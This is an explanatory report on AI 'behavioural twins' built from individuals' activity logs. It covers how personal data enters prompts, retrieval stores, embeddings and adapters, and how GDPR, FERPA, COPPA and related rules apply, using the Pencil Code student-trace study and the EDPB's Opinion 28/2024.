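# Governing AI models trained to reproduce a specific person's behaviour from activity logs

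## How a model of one person is made, and the legal terms that apply to it

A behavioural twin is a computer model built to predict or reproduce how one identifiable person acts or answers questions. Researchers and companies also call it a digital twin, a clone or a personal agent. Twins are often built from activity logs, which are time-stamped records of what a person did on a system, such as edits, clicks, keystrokes, screenshots and messages. School platforms, phones, work computers and messaging apps all keep such logs, mostly for other purposes. Most published twins have come from surveys and interviews that researchers ran to build them. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) instead used an existing German household survey as a stand-in for the customer records that firms already hold. A twin built from existing data needs no further cooperation from the person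 it copies, which causes much of the legal difficulty.

Current twins mostly run on a large language model, a system that continues a text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives when it is used. Information about a person can go into either.

### One log, four constructions

Take an invented clerk, Ruth, in the accounts office of a wholesaler. Her work computer recorded this one day:

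- 09:02 opens invoice 4471
- 09:06 changes the due date, then undoes the change
- 09:07 writes to Piet: "did we say 30 days or 60? he always pushes"
- 09:31 approves the invoice
- 12:40 searches for "migraine clinic open saturday"

Nobody could build a convincing Ruth from five lines, but they are enough to follow the information around. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, write the general scheme for feeding a person's records to a model as

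y = f(q ⊕ φ(C))

C is the person's record, φ selects or condenses it, q is the question, ⊕ joins the output of φ to q, f is the language model and y is the answer. Putting records in the prompt, retrieval and user embeddings are all choices of φ, though a user embedding often comes with changes to f as well. Fine-tuning changes f directly.

The simplest choice is to paste the whole log above the question and add an instruction to answer as Ruth would. The builder can also have a model condense the log first. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used both forms, with about 128,000 characters of survey answers per person and a summary of about 13,000. Neither method changes the model's weights. Ruth's information is in a text file, any summary of it, and each request to the model. If an outside company runs the model,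 that company receives the text every time and may keep it. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose models that anyone can download, partly because some regulated settings prohibit sending data to an outside service. Anyone who can read the file can copy the twin. Deleting the twin only requires erasing the file, the summary and the stored requests. The model then retains nothing of Ruth, unless the company has already used those requests to train something.

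Retrieval suits a log too long to paste into a prompt. A program cuts the log into chunks and computes for each chunk a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the program computes the same kind of list for it, finds the nearest chunks and puts only those in the prompt. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) built a store of such chunks for each participant from the web pages in that person's Google search history, and placed the five best-matching chunks ahead of each question. If asked how Ruth would treat a supplier who wants different terms, a good retriever would fetch the 09:07 message and leave out the migraine search. A poor retriever might include the search, and *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists the exposure of information unrelated to the request among the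 hazards of personalisation.

*IntPro* (2026) notes that the records in a retrieval system stay outside the shared model's weights. The operator of the database can copy all of them. Someone who chats with the twin gets only what comes out in its answers, though that could be a lot over many questions. Records can be deleted line by line, and once a chunk and its numbers are removed, the next answer is produced without them. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* describes systems that borrow records from other users when a person's own history is thin. Ruth's lines might therefore turn up in the prompt of Piet's twin, and a request to delete them would have to apply there too.

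A user embedding is a list of numbers that represents one person inside a model shared by many people. Suppose an engineer gives each of the wholesaler's 400 clerks a list of 64 numbers, random at first, and trains one model on all 400 logs to predict what each clerk does next. When the model makes a wrong prediction about Ruth, the training procedure adjusts both her 64 numbers and the shared weights. The shared weights end up encoding the habits that clerks have in common, while what sets Ruth apart is largely encoded in her list. In another version, which Liu and colleagues trace through several systems, a separate network called an encoder computes the list from a person's history, and the language model processes it like a few extra words at the start of the prompt.

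Nobody can spot a migraine by looking at the 64 numbers, but someone with access to the model can run it and see what it predicts. The list is easy to copy but nearly useless without the shared model, so in practice the operator of that model controls the twin. Erasing Ruth's list is quick and stops the operator from running her twin, but her log also helped set the shared weights, and erasing the list doesn't change those. The sure remedy is to retrain the shared model without her log, which costs about as much as the original training. Some methods spread a person's traces further by representing each user partly through the differences between that user's responses and other people's responses to similar material. With such a method, Ruth's log would also have affected her colleagues' lists.

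That leaves fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, which changes its weights. A full changed copy for every person would take up a great deal of storage, so builders usually train an adapter, a small add-on, and leave the original model as it was. In the commonest type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, a large table of weights W becomes

W + BA

where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a thickness of 16, B and A hold 16,000 each. The training procedure hides the next piece of Ruth's text, has the model guess it, and adjusts B and A to make the right guess likelier, over and over, without touching W. Wigbels and colleagues did this with a refinement of LoRA, so that the same person's search history existed both as a retrieval store and as a personal adapter on one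 shared model. To check that an adapter holds something of its owner in particular, they compare how well it predicts that person's unseen documents with how well it predicts other people's.

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) proposes one adapter for each user and describes the adapter's numbers as containing "personal behavior history and preferences". For a small model, the adapter file can be small enough to email. Anyone who has it and the base model, which is often a free download, can run the twin without the log. Erasing the log therefore doesn't disable the twin, whereas erasing a retrieval store would disable a twin that relies on it. Removing an adapter-based twin requires finding and deleting every copy of the adapter.

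A personal adapter is easier to remove completely than an embedding in a shared model, because deleting it leaves nothing of Ruth's log in the base model or in anyone else's adapter. But its owner cannot reliably remove a single line of the log from it. To remove the migraine search, the builder has to retrain the adapter on a log without it. The adapter was also trained on information about Piet, since some of the messages concern him. The separation between users fails when builders pool adapters, as in a scheme Liu and colleagues describe, which cuts adapters into pieces, keeps the pieces in a common pool and assembles a new user's adapter from other users' pieces. A person who trains the adapter on their own machine can hold the only copy, at least until they share it.

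Builders combine these methods. The one-adapter-per-user scheme can also add retrieved records and a written profile to the prompt, and *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) pairs written instructions with retrieval from a store of private messages. Someone chatting with a finished twin usually cannot tell which methods it uses, so they have to ask the builder what deletion would involve.

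### Profiles, deepfakes and assistants

An advertiser's profile of Ruth would be a row of labels and scores, such as "works in accounts", "likely to respond to software offers" and "may have migraines". The profile classifies her, while a twin writes her next message to Piet. Kinzinger and Hartmann make a related distinction between a persona, which represents a segment of people who share a few traits, and a twin of one real individual. An analyst can group twins into any segment but cannot recover individuals from a persona.

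A deepfake copies a person's face or voice, and someone else normally supplies the words. A twin generates the words or clicks itself, and may have no face or voice. The two can be combined, as when a cloned voice reads out a twin's answers, but a law on faked pictures and recordings could easily fail to cover a twin that produces only text.

The assistant that adapts to its user is much more closely related to the twin. It uses the same techniques, and the survey by Liu and colleagues covers assistants of this sort, which they expressly separate from work on mimicking characters. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish a personalised agent, which is a tool fitted to its user, from a personal agent, which replicates the user. An assistant answers Ruth in the short sentences she prefers, whereas a twin answers Piet as if it were Ruth. If the records are in a prompt or a retrieval store, a new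 instruction may be enough to turn the assistant into the twin, so the distinction depends on what the operator does with the system and can change quickly.

### The terms of European data protection law

Most of the legal terms come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. It applies to organisations established in the Union and to those elsewhere that monitor the behaviour of people in the Union. It does not cover what a private individual does in a purely personal or household setting, but it does cover companies that provide the means for doing it. It also does not cover data about dead people, though member states may make their own rules for such data.

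Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (*CHAPTER I*, general provisions) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. The person need not be named, since a staff number, a location, an online identifier or a combination of facts is enough if it identifies them directly or indirectly. Processing is almost anything done with such data, from collection to erasure. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates something about a person, which includes predicting their performance at work or their behaviour. A twin that forecasts Ruth's next step seems to fit that definition as well as the advertiser's scores do, despite any practical difference between them.

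Data are pseudonymised when an organisation replaces the name with a code and keeps the key separately, under safeguards. They are still personal data, because someone with the key can identify the person. The law does not cover anonymous data, but the test for anonymity is demanding. In the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, the European Union tells organisations to consider every means that they or anyone else would be reasonably likely to use to identify the person, including singling someone out, and to weigh cost, time and available technology. To make a twin of one person, a builder must know which lines of a log belong together. A log that keeps them together under the code "clerk 212" is still good for making a twin, but it is pseudonymised at best for as long as someone could trace the code to Ruth. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together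 Europe's data protection regulators, has given an opinion on whether the finished weights are themselves personal data.

White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Commission had proposed changing the definition of personal data, so that data need not count as personal even where they could be used to identify someone. The member states rejected this. Their position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October, keeps the present definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. At that point the European Parliament had not agreed its own position, so the 2016 text still applied.

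The controller is the person or body that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. If the wholesaler decides to build a twin of Ruth and hires a firm to host it, the wholesaler is the controller, and the firm is a processor as long as it does not use her log for its own purposes.

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Either the person has consented, or the processing is necessary for a contract with that person, to meet a legal obligation, to protect someone's life or other vital interests, to carry out a public task, or for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. The person's interests and rights can override that last basis, particularly when the person is a child, and public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks. According to the European Union's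 recitals, one should also consider what the person could reasonably expect when the data was collected.

Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and it has the most detailed conditions. Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed by a statement or clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. For consent to be informed, the person must know at least who the controller is and what the data will be used for. For it to be freely given, they must have a real choice and be able to refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. Consent is less likely to count as freely given if there is a clear imbalance of power between the two sides, or if a single yes covers several operations that the person might have wanted to judge separately.

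Article 7 also requires the controller to be able to prove consent, to keep the request in plain language and distinct from other matters, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Withdrawal affects later processing but does not make earlier processing unlawful. The same article calls for close scrutiny where a company makes a service conditional on consent to data use that the service does not need. For online services offered directly to children, a child can consent alone from 16, or from a lower age set by a member state, which cannot be below 13. Below the age that applies, a parent must give or authorise the consent. Consent covers only data about the person who gives it, so Ruth cannot consent for Piet.

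Article 9 gives stronger protection to special category data. These are data revealing someone's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, along with genetic data, data on health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. The article bans processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent for a stated purpose or certain needs under employment law. An ordinary work log can easily include health information, as the 12:40 search shows. Biometric data can include behavioural characteristics, so the rhythm of Ruth's typing could qualify if software used it to confirm that she was at the keyboard. It is less clear that the ban would apply to a program that only reproduced the rhythm, because Article 9 covers biometric data only when they are used for identification.

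Purpose limitation is probably the term that matters most for old logs. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not then process them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. If the wholesaler kept Ruth's log to audit payments and now wants to train a twin on it, the new purpose must be compatible with the old one unless she consents or a law provides for the new use. To judge compatibility, Article 6(4) requires the wholesaler to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which the data were collected, how sensitive they are, how the new use could affect her, and what safeguards exist. The European Union treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes, subject to safeguards, so the definition of research matters. The member states' October position would add a definition of scientific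 research to the law, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

United States law has no single set of equivalents for these terms because it regulates privacy by sector. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act governs education records at schools that take federal money. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act governs what online services may collect from children under 13. Employers are subject to federal rules on intercepting communications and varying state rules on monitoring staff, and several states, including California, have general privacy statutes. The American rules for the same kind of log would therefore depend on whether Ruth was a pupil on a school platform, a twelve-year-old using a phone app or a clerk at an office computer.

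## Pencil Code: models of individual students and the law of school records

The pupil on a school platform has more than a million real counterparts on Pencil Code, a free website where children learn to program by steering a turtle that draws on the screen, composing music or writing interactive stories. Each time a pupil runs a program, the browser sends it to the site's server. For *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (2025), Ross, Srivastava and colleagues used the server's records of those requests from 2015 to 2024 to train language models with a user embedding for every pupil.

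Each record held the time, the program's title, its code at that time, and a hash of the username (a string of characters that stands in for the name). Ross and colleagues grouped records with the same hash and title, sorted each group by time, and called each sequence a trace. They had 3.8 million traces from 1.3 million usernames, an average of just under three per username.

Suppose Ines, an eleven-year-old, is writing a program to draw a snowman. She draws one circle, makes it bigger, adds a second circle in the wrong place, deletes it, tries again and finally colours the hat. The trace of her edits shows that she had trouble with coordinates, and for how long, while her finished program shows only the result.

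The main model is GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Ross and colleagues trained it further on the traces and added a small network that turns each hashed username into an embedding of 768 numbers. Given Ines's hash and the title "snowman", the model writes a series of attempts she might make. The result is a crude behavioural twin of Ines that runs only inside the shared model.

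For comparison, the team trained one model only on finished programs and another on artificial traces that build the finished program one instruction at a time. Real pupils also delete code and change their minds, and only the model trained on real traces reproduced much of that behaviour.

### What the 768 numbers give away

Ross and colleagues trained probes to find out what information the embeddings contain. A probe is a small separate model that takes a pupil's embedding, which is a list of numbers, and predicts one known fact about her, such as how many comments she usually writes in her code. If it predicts well for pupils who were not in its training data, the embeddings must contain information about that fact. As a control, the team also trained probes on shuffled data, in which the embeddings no longer matched the pupils.

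One of the facts was goal backtracking. Take the last program in a trace, p_T, as the pupil's goal, and let d(p_t, p_T) be the number of changes that separate her program at step t from it. Her backtracking ratio is the share of edits that increase this distance:

b = (number of edits with d(p_t+1, p_T) > d(p_t, p_T)) / (number of edits)

If the distances in Ines's trace are 40, 25, 31, 12 and 0, one of her four edits took her further from the snowman, so b is 0.25.

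The embeddings contain information about how much a pupil backtracks on average, how long she spends on an assignment and how many comments she writes. The team measured this as a correlation across pupils, so a probe gives a rough idea of where Ines stands relative to others, but not an exact figure for her.

Further probes used the model's internal state partway through a trace to predict whether the pupil would backtrack later, how many more attempts she would make, how many more seconds she would spend and whether her final program would run. All of them beat the shuffled control. But the team tested them on familiar assignments and on pupils with 20 to 200 traces in the training data, who use the site far more than the average child there.

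A school that holds the log can count Ines's comments without any probe. The probes matter more if a vendor deletes the log but keeps the model, because the vendor still has a summary of her habits and can query it. Ross and colleagues want to use such predictions to spot a pupil who is about to struggle, or an assignment that is too hard. A vendor could also put them in a report to whoever decides which class she joins next year. The study does not support that use, because the logs contain no grades or teachers' judgements to check the predictions against.

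Comments in the code showed that whole classes were sharing certain accounts, so the embeddings for those accounts do not describe an individual child. A vendor that overlooked this would attribute the class's habits to whichever pupil it had on file for the account.

### A new pupil, a borrowed embedding and the failures

A new pupil's 768 numbers start out random. To see how quickly they become informative, Ross and colleagues froze the shared model and trained only the part tied to the new pupil, using her first trace, then her first two, and so on up to ten. They tested it each time on her later work. The generated programs resembled her real ones more closely after a single trace, and the improvement levelled off at about four traces.

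The model learned the year in which she was working almost at once, and its estimate of how many attempts she makes also improved. Its estimates of her backtracking and commenting improved slightly over the first two traces and then stalled. So this method can learn most of what it is able to learn about a student from a few short exercises, but it learned the least personal facts fastest.

The team also took programs that had crashed, including one that used a colour the system doesn't have, "babyblue", and let the model continue the trace. It reached a working program at least 60 per cent of the time, against roughly 40 to 45 per cent for the model trained on artificial traces. When they replaced the pupil's embedding with that of a "strong student", the pupil with the least backtracking among those who had completed more than 20 different programs, more of the repairs worked, but the repaired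 programs looked less like what the real pupil went on to write.

The label "strong" is generous, because that pupil earned it by seldom moving away from the finished program. A child who tries things just to see what they do would rank low on the same measure. The model of this pupil was also used to correct other children's work, presumably without her knowledge.

The model could not predict how a new pupil would behave from her ID alone, which is unsurprising because the numbers representing her are random. It also did badly when a known pupil started a program with an unfamiliar title. Ross and colleagues measured resemblance with BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. In a check with a larger model of a billion weights, the score was 0.284 for known pupils on known titles, 0.276 for unknown pupils on known titles and 0.059 for known pupils on unknown titles.

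Those three figures matter to anyone who hopes for or fears a faithful copy of a child. On this measure, knowing the assignment helped a great deal but knowing the pupil added almost nothing, since the gap between known and unknown pupils is smaller than the margin of error. Ross and colleagues partly blame titles such as "somethingforclass", which give no clue to the program. Both models are also very small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might learn more from the same logs.

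### Whether the law of school records covers a free website

The detailed rules under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) are in the U.S. Department of Education's *34 CFR Part 99*. Under section 99.1, the rules apply to schools, and to the authorities that run them, that receive money from a Department programme. A website that teaches children for free is not normally a school or such an authority, so FERPA affects it only through the schools that the rules bind.

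Whether it does depends on how section 99.3 defines an education record. The record must be directly related to a student and maintained by the school or a party acting for the school. Information recorded in any way can count as a record. Ines's trace easily meets the first requirement. Whether it meets the second depends on how she came to the site.

If the student found Pencil Code at home, nobody is keeping her trace on a school's behalf, so FERPA does not apply. If her district has a contract that puts the site under its control, the trace is very likely an education record, even though it is stored on someone else's server. The answer is less clear if a teacher simply tells the class to use the site. Pencil Code's *Privacy Policy* lets anyone write and run programs without registering, and asks those who do register not to use their real names, so the school need not provide anything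 from its files. The U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014) answers whether FERPA protects student information in such services with "It depends", and tells schools to decide case by case. It also says that a website's standard terms of service can sometimes serve as a contract.

Ross and colleagues got their logs from Pencil Code rather than from schools, so FERPA probably did not apply to the transfer, except perhaps for pupils whose schools had an agreement with the site. FERPA could therefore protect one child's logs but not those of another who wrote the same program, depending on an agreement that neither has seen. The ethics board at the researchers' institution classed the use of the data as exempt.

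Where FERPA does apply, it probably covers the embedding as well as the trace. The 768 numbers are recorded information, and they relate directly to Ines for as long as someone can link them to her. Her parents could ask to inspect them, and the school would have at most 45 days to comply. They could also seek a correction if they thought the record inaccurate or misleading. But they could not interpret a printout of 768 decimals, and nobody could identify which number was wrong. To make these rights useful, a school would have to show parents what the vendor predicts from the numbers. The regulation, whose definitions date from 2011 or earlier, has no provision on that. Separately, the Justice Department has released an opinion on parents' access. In *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement*, AASA, the school superintendents' association, interprets the opinion as a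 sign of tougher enforcement.

### Sharing records without a parent's consent

FERPA generally requires a parent to sign and date a consent before a school discloses identifiable information from a student's records. The consent must specify the records, the purpose and the recipients. Students give this consent themselves once they turn 18 or enter college. Section 99.31 lists the exceptions, and vendors and researchers mostly rely on three of them.

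Most online services use the exception for school officials. A school may treat an outside company as one of its own officials if the company does a job that employees would otherwise do, the school directly controls how the company uses and keeps the records, and the company does not pass them on without permission. In a yearly notice to parents, the school must also explain who counts as an official and what counts as a legitimate educational interest.

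In examples from the U.S. Department of Education's 2014 guidance, a tutoring company may use data about individual pupils to personalise their lessons. A company that supplies email and document software may use identifiable data to improve the service it was hired to provide, but not to target advertisements at pupils. A company that logs keystrokes, time online and success rates may use those logs to develop new products once it has removed everything that identifies a pupil, unless its contract forbids this.

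On that reading, a district could hire a firm to build models that reproduce each pupil's behaviour for use in tutoring, without asking parents for consent. The firm could not sell the models or use them to target advertisements. FERPA controls who receives a record and what they may use it for, but sets no separate limit on what they may infer from it about the child.

The studies exception suits a university team better. A school may give identifiable records to an organisation conducting a study on the school's behalf to develop predictive tests, administer student aid or improve instruction. A written agreement must specify the study's purpose, scope and duration, and the information involved. The study must not allow anyone outside the organisation to identify the pupils. The organisation must destroy the identifiable information when it is no longer needed for the study, by a date set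 in the agreement.

The U.S. Department of Education (2008) explained when it revised this provision that the words "for, or on behalf of" rule out a study that the organisation conducts for itself or another party. The school need not have proposed the study or agree with its results, but it must keep control of its records. An organisation that fails to destroy the records loses access to that school's records for at least five years.

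A project like that of Ross and colleagues could qualify if a district wanted it to improve teaching, but not if a company wanted training data for its own model. The duty to destroy is harder to apply to a trained model. The team would have to delete the traces and, if the reasoning above is right, any embedding that someone could still link to a pupil. The shared weights would still reflect the traces, and neither the regulation nor the 2008 explanation addresses this.

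The remaining route is de-identification. A school, or a company that has received its records, may release them to anyone after removing all identifiable information and reasonably determining that nobody can identify a pupil from them. It must consider earlier releases and other reasonably available information. A pupil counts as identifiable if a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, could identify the pupil with reasonable certainty. FERPA generally doesn't restrict what the recipient does with de-identified records, and it never requires the recipient to destroy them.

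Personal information is difficult to remove from children's programs. Before releasing their data, Ross and colleagues examined 2,000 log entries that contained longer strings or comments. They found 112 web links that might identify someone, two school names, two places and 347 names, though the count of names included false positives such as "Times New Roman". They then removed known first names, all links and every string of one or two words. They also dropped any trace with "name" in its title, because some assignments had children draw their own names. The study's results come from models trained on the data before this cleaning, but the publicly released model was trained on the cleaned version.

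### A hashed username as a record code

Section 99.31(b)(2) allows a school to attach a code to each de-identified record so that education researchers can match records that belong to the same pupil. Suppose Ines's district creates these codes by hashing usernames. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and the function cannot practically be reversed. Her username, ines6b, might become 7c1e40.

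The rule forbids the district to disclose how it makes the codes, or anything else that would let the recipient identify a pupil from a code. Keeping the method secret gives little protection here, because only a few hash functions are in common use and all are public. A researcher who has a class list, or who guesses that usernames follow the pattern ines6b, omar6b, can hash each candidate username and compare the results with the codes in the data, such as 7c1e40. For a class of 28 this takes a fraction of a second. The district can block the attack by mixing a secret key into every hash, since an outsider without the key cannot compute the candidates' hashes.

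The next condition is that the code must not be based on a social security number "or other personal information", a phrase the regulation doesn't define. On the plain words of the rule, the hashed username fails this condition even with a secret key, because the code is still computed from the username. The username is personal because the site uses it to tell Ines from everyone else and her teacher knows whose it is, though a district might argue that a nickname is not personal.

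The district can avoid the problem by giving each pupil a random number and restricting access to the table that links numbers to usernames. Ross and colleagues describe their codes as "a random hash of the user ID", which could mean either random numbers or codes computed from the IDs. FERPA probably did not apply to their data, so the difference would not have mattered legally for them, but a district that used their description in its own procedure would have to choose between the two methods.

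The provision also limits use of the code to identifying de-identified records for education research. The U.S. Department of Education explained in 2008 that this rules out matching the records with data from another source. A researcher could train one embedding per code, but a vendor could not then use the code to link Ines's embedding to test results from elsewhere or to activate a personal tutor for her. The Department also warned that coded records carry a higher risk of re-identification than uncoded ones, and conceded that researchers may be unable to fully de-identify data that follow a student over time and still keep them useful. A public download of coded traces, open to anyone for any purpose, would not fit the provision.

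### Children's consent in America and Europe

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies more directly than FERPA because it binds the website's operator. It covers services directed to children under 13 and services whose operators know they are collecting personal information from such children. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, published the first major update to its rule since 2013 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The update took effect that June, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply (National Law Review, 2025).

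The FTC said in its commentary on the update that disclosing a child's personal information to train or develop AI is not integral to a website or online service, so an operator needs separate, verifiable parental consent to do it (Akin Gump, *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children*, 2025). The update also prohibits keeping children's data indefinitely. Operators must publish their business reason for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it, and the FTC warned that they will be liable if they miss their own deadline (Data Protection Report, *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement*, 2025).

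The position on AI concerns disclosure to third parties. A commercial rival of Pencil Code would now need separate parental consent to give an outside laboratory identifiable traces of ten-year-olds. A company that trained its own model on the same traces would not be disclosing them, so it would not need that separate consent. It would still need the ordinary parental consent to collect and use the data, and would have to delete them on time. COPPA may not cover Pencil Code, since it generally applies to commercial services, but Pencil Code's privacy policy says that it follows COPPA anyway.

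In a classroom, parents may never see the request for consent. The FTC has long accepted that a school can consent on parents' behalf in limited circumstances. It proposed writing this into the COPPA rule but left it out of the 2025 update, so the practice still rests on guidance.

States have filled some of the gaps. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, passed in 2014, applies to operators of services designed and marketed for schools, whether or not they have a contract with one. They may not sell pupils' information, use it for targeted advertising or build a profile of a pupil except for school purposes. They must delete a pupil's data if the school asks. The Act expressly permits adaptive and customised learning, so a twin that chose Ines's next exercise would probably be lawful, while one that helped a toy company guess what she wanted would not. Unions are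 trying to get similar protection by agreement. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entered a student privacy agreement with teachers' unions. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reported that Randi Weingarten, the president of one of the unions, hopes its safeguards will one day be "embedded in law".

The General Data Protection Regulation protects a child's data whatever type of institution holds them, so it would apply to Ines's trace both at home and at school, provided the operator came within its territorial reach. Its recitals call for specific protection when someone uses children's data to create personality or user profiles, and the 768 numbers in a student's embedding come close to such a profile. Ross and colleagues thank Pencil Code for "anonymized" logs, but European law would treat the hash like the code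 on Ruth's log, which makes the traces pseudonymised at best. The European Data Protection Board's opinion on trained models bears on whether an embedding is itself personal data.

Consent is a poor legal basis for a twin that a school requires, because a child can hardly refuse her teacher and her parents may worry about how refusing would affect her. A state school would more naturally rely on its public task, and would then have to show that teaching her requires a model of her habits. It would also have to explain why it may now train that model on a log kept to save her drawings. The EU's AI Act adds duties for some systems that assess pupils or decide on their admission.

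The United Kingdom kept the same basic rules after leaving the European Union and lets children consent to online services from 13. Its regulator's Children's Code adds that online services under-18s are likely to use should keep profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, and should collect only the data they need for the part of the service the child is actually using. The code doesn't apply to schools themselves, and whether it covers a company working for a school depends largely on whether the company only follows the school's instructions or has purposes of its own. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since added a statutory duty to consider children's need for greater protection.

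### Simulated students as a test bed for tutoring

Teachers and software companies would like to try a new hint or lesson on a model before they try it on Ines. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe an obstacle they call the competence paradox: the developer asks a broadly capable language model to behave like someone who understands only part of the subject, but the model cannot unlearn the rest. It may make a beginner's mistake and then avoid the same mistake when the question is reworded, whereas a student with a real misconception would make it both times.

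In *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas (2026) used student logs from a Python course at the United States Air Force Academy. They turned the logs into conversations in which a student submits code, an automatic grader tests it and reports the result, and the student tries again. They then fine-tuned small Qwen models on 1,762 of these conversations from 448 students.

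A further round of training used pairs of submissions by the same student. In each pair, one was the student's actual next attempt, and the other was a later attempt with a different grade. This round adjusted the model's weights to favour the actual next attempt, so that the model would learn not to jump ahead to the answer.

In the test, each model received the start of a conversation from the following year and continued it for up to five attempts. Coverage is the share of the real student's attempts for which the model also produced an attempt. It falls when the model solves the task too early and stops. Grade proximity is 1 minus the gap between the student's grade and the model's, so if the student passed three of eight tests and the model passed five, the score is 0.75. Code similarity measures how alike their programs are.

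| Model | Coverage | Grade proximity | Code similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted to act as a novice | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Qwen, 4 billion weights, prompted only | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| The same Qwen model, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| The same, with the paired training added | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

GPT-5-mini did worst because it kept getting the answer right, despite being told to act as a novice. It is a small model from 2025, and the team ran it with minimal reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. But greater ability might easily make this problem worse.

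These models all imitate novices in general, not any one student. They adapt to an individual only through the attempts they have just read, and Koutcheme and colleagues leave the use of a student's earlier assignments to future work. The logs still come from real people, and this is one reason the team chose open-weight models, which anyone can download and train on their own machines. They argue that student data are sensitive and belong to institutions, and that an institution that trains its own model need not send the logs to an outside company. They also wanted to avoid the cost of commercial models and dependence on their suppliers, and to teach the model habits that a prompt could not elicit. Training in-house keeps the data with the university but gives students no more control over them.

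Keeping the logs on site doesn't stop a model trained on them from memorising their contents. Yuan and colleagues warn that a model trained on educational traces may memorise private information and reproduce it. In the same paper, they recommend simulated students as a source of "privacy-compliant" data for training other systems. Given the risk they describe, that data can be privacy-compliant only if someone checks what the simulator has memorised before sharing its output.

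Yuan and colleagues' proposal for improving validity increases this tension. They want every developer to specify what the simulated student knows, where its errors come from and how it changes with teaching. Their scale runs from E0, where the developer specifies none of these details, to E4, where the developer has learned or calibrated them from records of real learners. The top level therefore requires the most detailed logs of children at work. The proposal is theoretical, and they have not tested whether simulators that follow it behave any better.

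The Pencil Code embeddings would struggle to meet the requirement about change. A single list of numbers represents all of a pupil's work, whether she used the site for a week or for several years, so it does not separately record what she learned in that time. Forecasting the effect of a lesson requires a model of how she responds to teaching. Yuan and colleagues describe a "pedagogical placebo" that can occur without such a model, in which a trainee teacher offers a simple hint, the simulated pupil appears to master the concept at once, and the trainee concludes that simple hints work.

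Koutcheme and colleagues have not yet tried their simulated students on a tutor either, and they say that someone must establish whether the models are useful for this. Their choice of data is another obstacle. They left out students who failed every test on an assignment, on the grounds that such logs often reflect a lack of serious effort, and 981 of the 1,000 test conversations end in full marks. A tutor that did well with these simulated students would therefore have been tested mainly on students who were going to pass anyway.

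## The European Data Protection Board's opinion on when a trained model is personal data

European law covers the log of Ines's programs for as long as someone can trace it to her. It is less clear whether the law also covers what a model has learned from the log. National regulators had no common answer, so in September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. It also asked how a company can rely on legitimate interest to train and run a model, and what follows if the company trained the model unlawfully.

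The board replied in December with its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National authorities must take "utmost account" of the opinion when they decide individual cases. If they don't, the board can take a binding decision, as the EDPB secretariat (2025) noted in webinar slides.

The EDPB left several issues out of its analysis, including special category data, automated decisions and whether a new purpose for data is compatible with the original one. All three matter for behavioural twins. On special category data, it only recalls a 2023 judgment about Meta. Under that judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the point of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the Article 9 ban, unless an exception applies. Ruth's search for a migraine clinic could therefore bring her entire work log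 under the ban.

### Models designed to imitate one person

The EDPB deals with imitation in a single paragraph. It observes that developers often train models on some people's data to draw conclusions about others, but design some models to provide personal data about the people whose data trained them. It says a model of the second kind necessarily includes information about those people, so it "cannot be considered anonymous". Its two examples are a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training.

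The rest of the EDPB's answer to the first question applies only to models not designed this way. A developer of a voice clone therefore gains nothing by proving that nobody can recover the original recordings.

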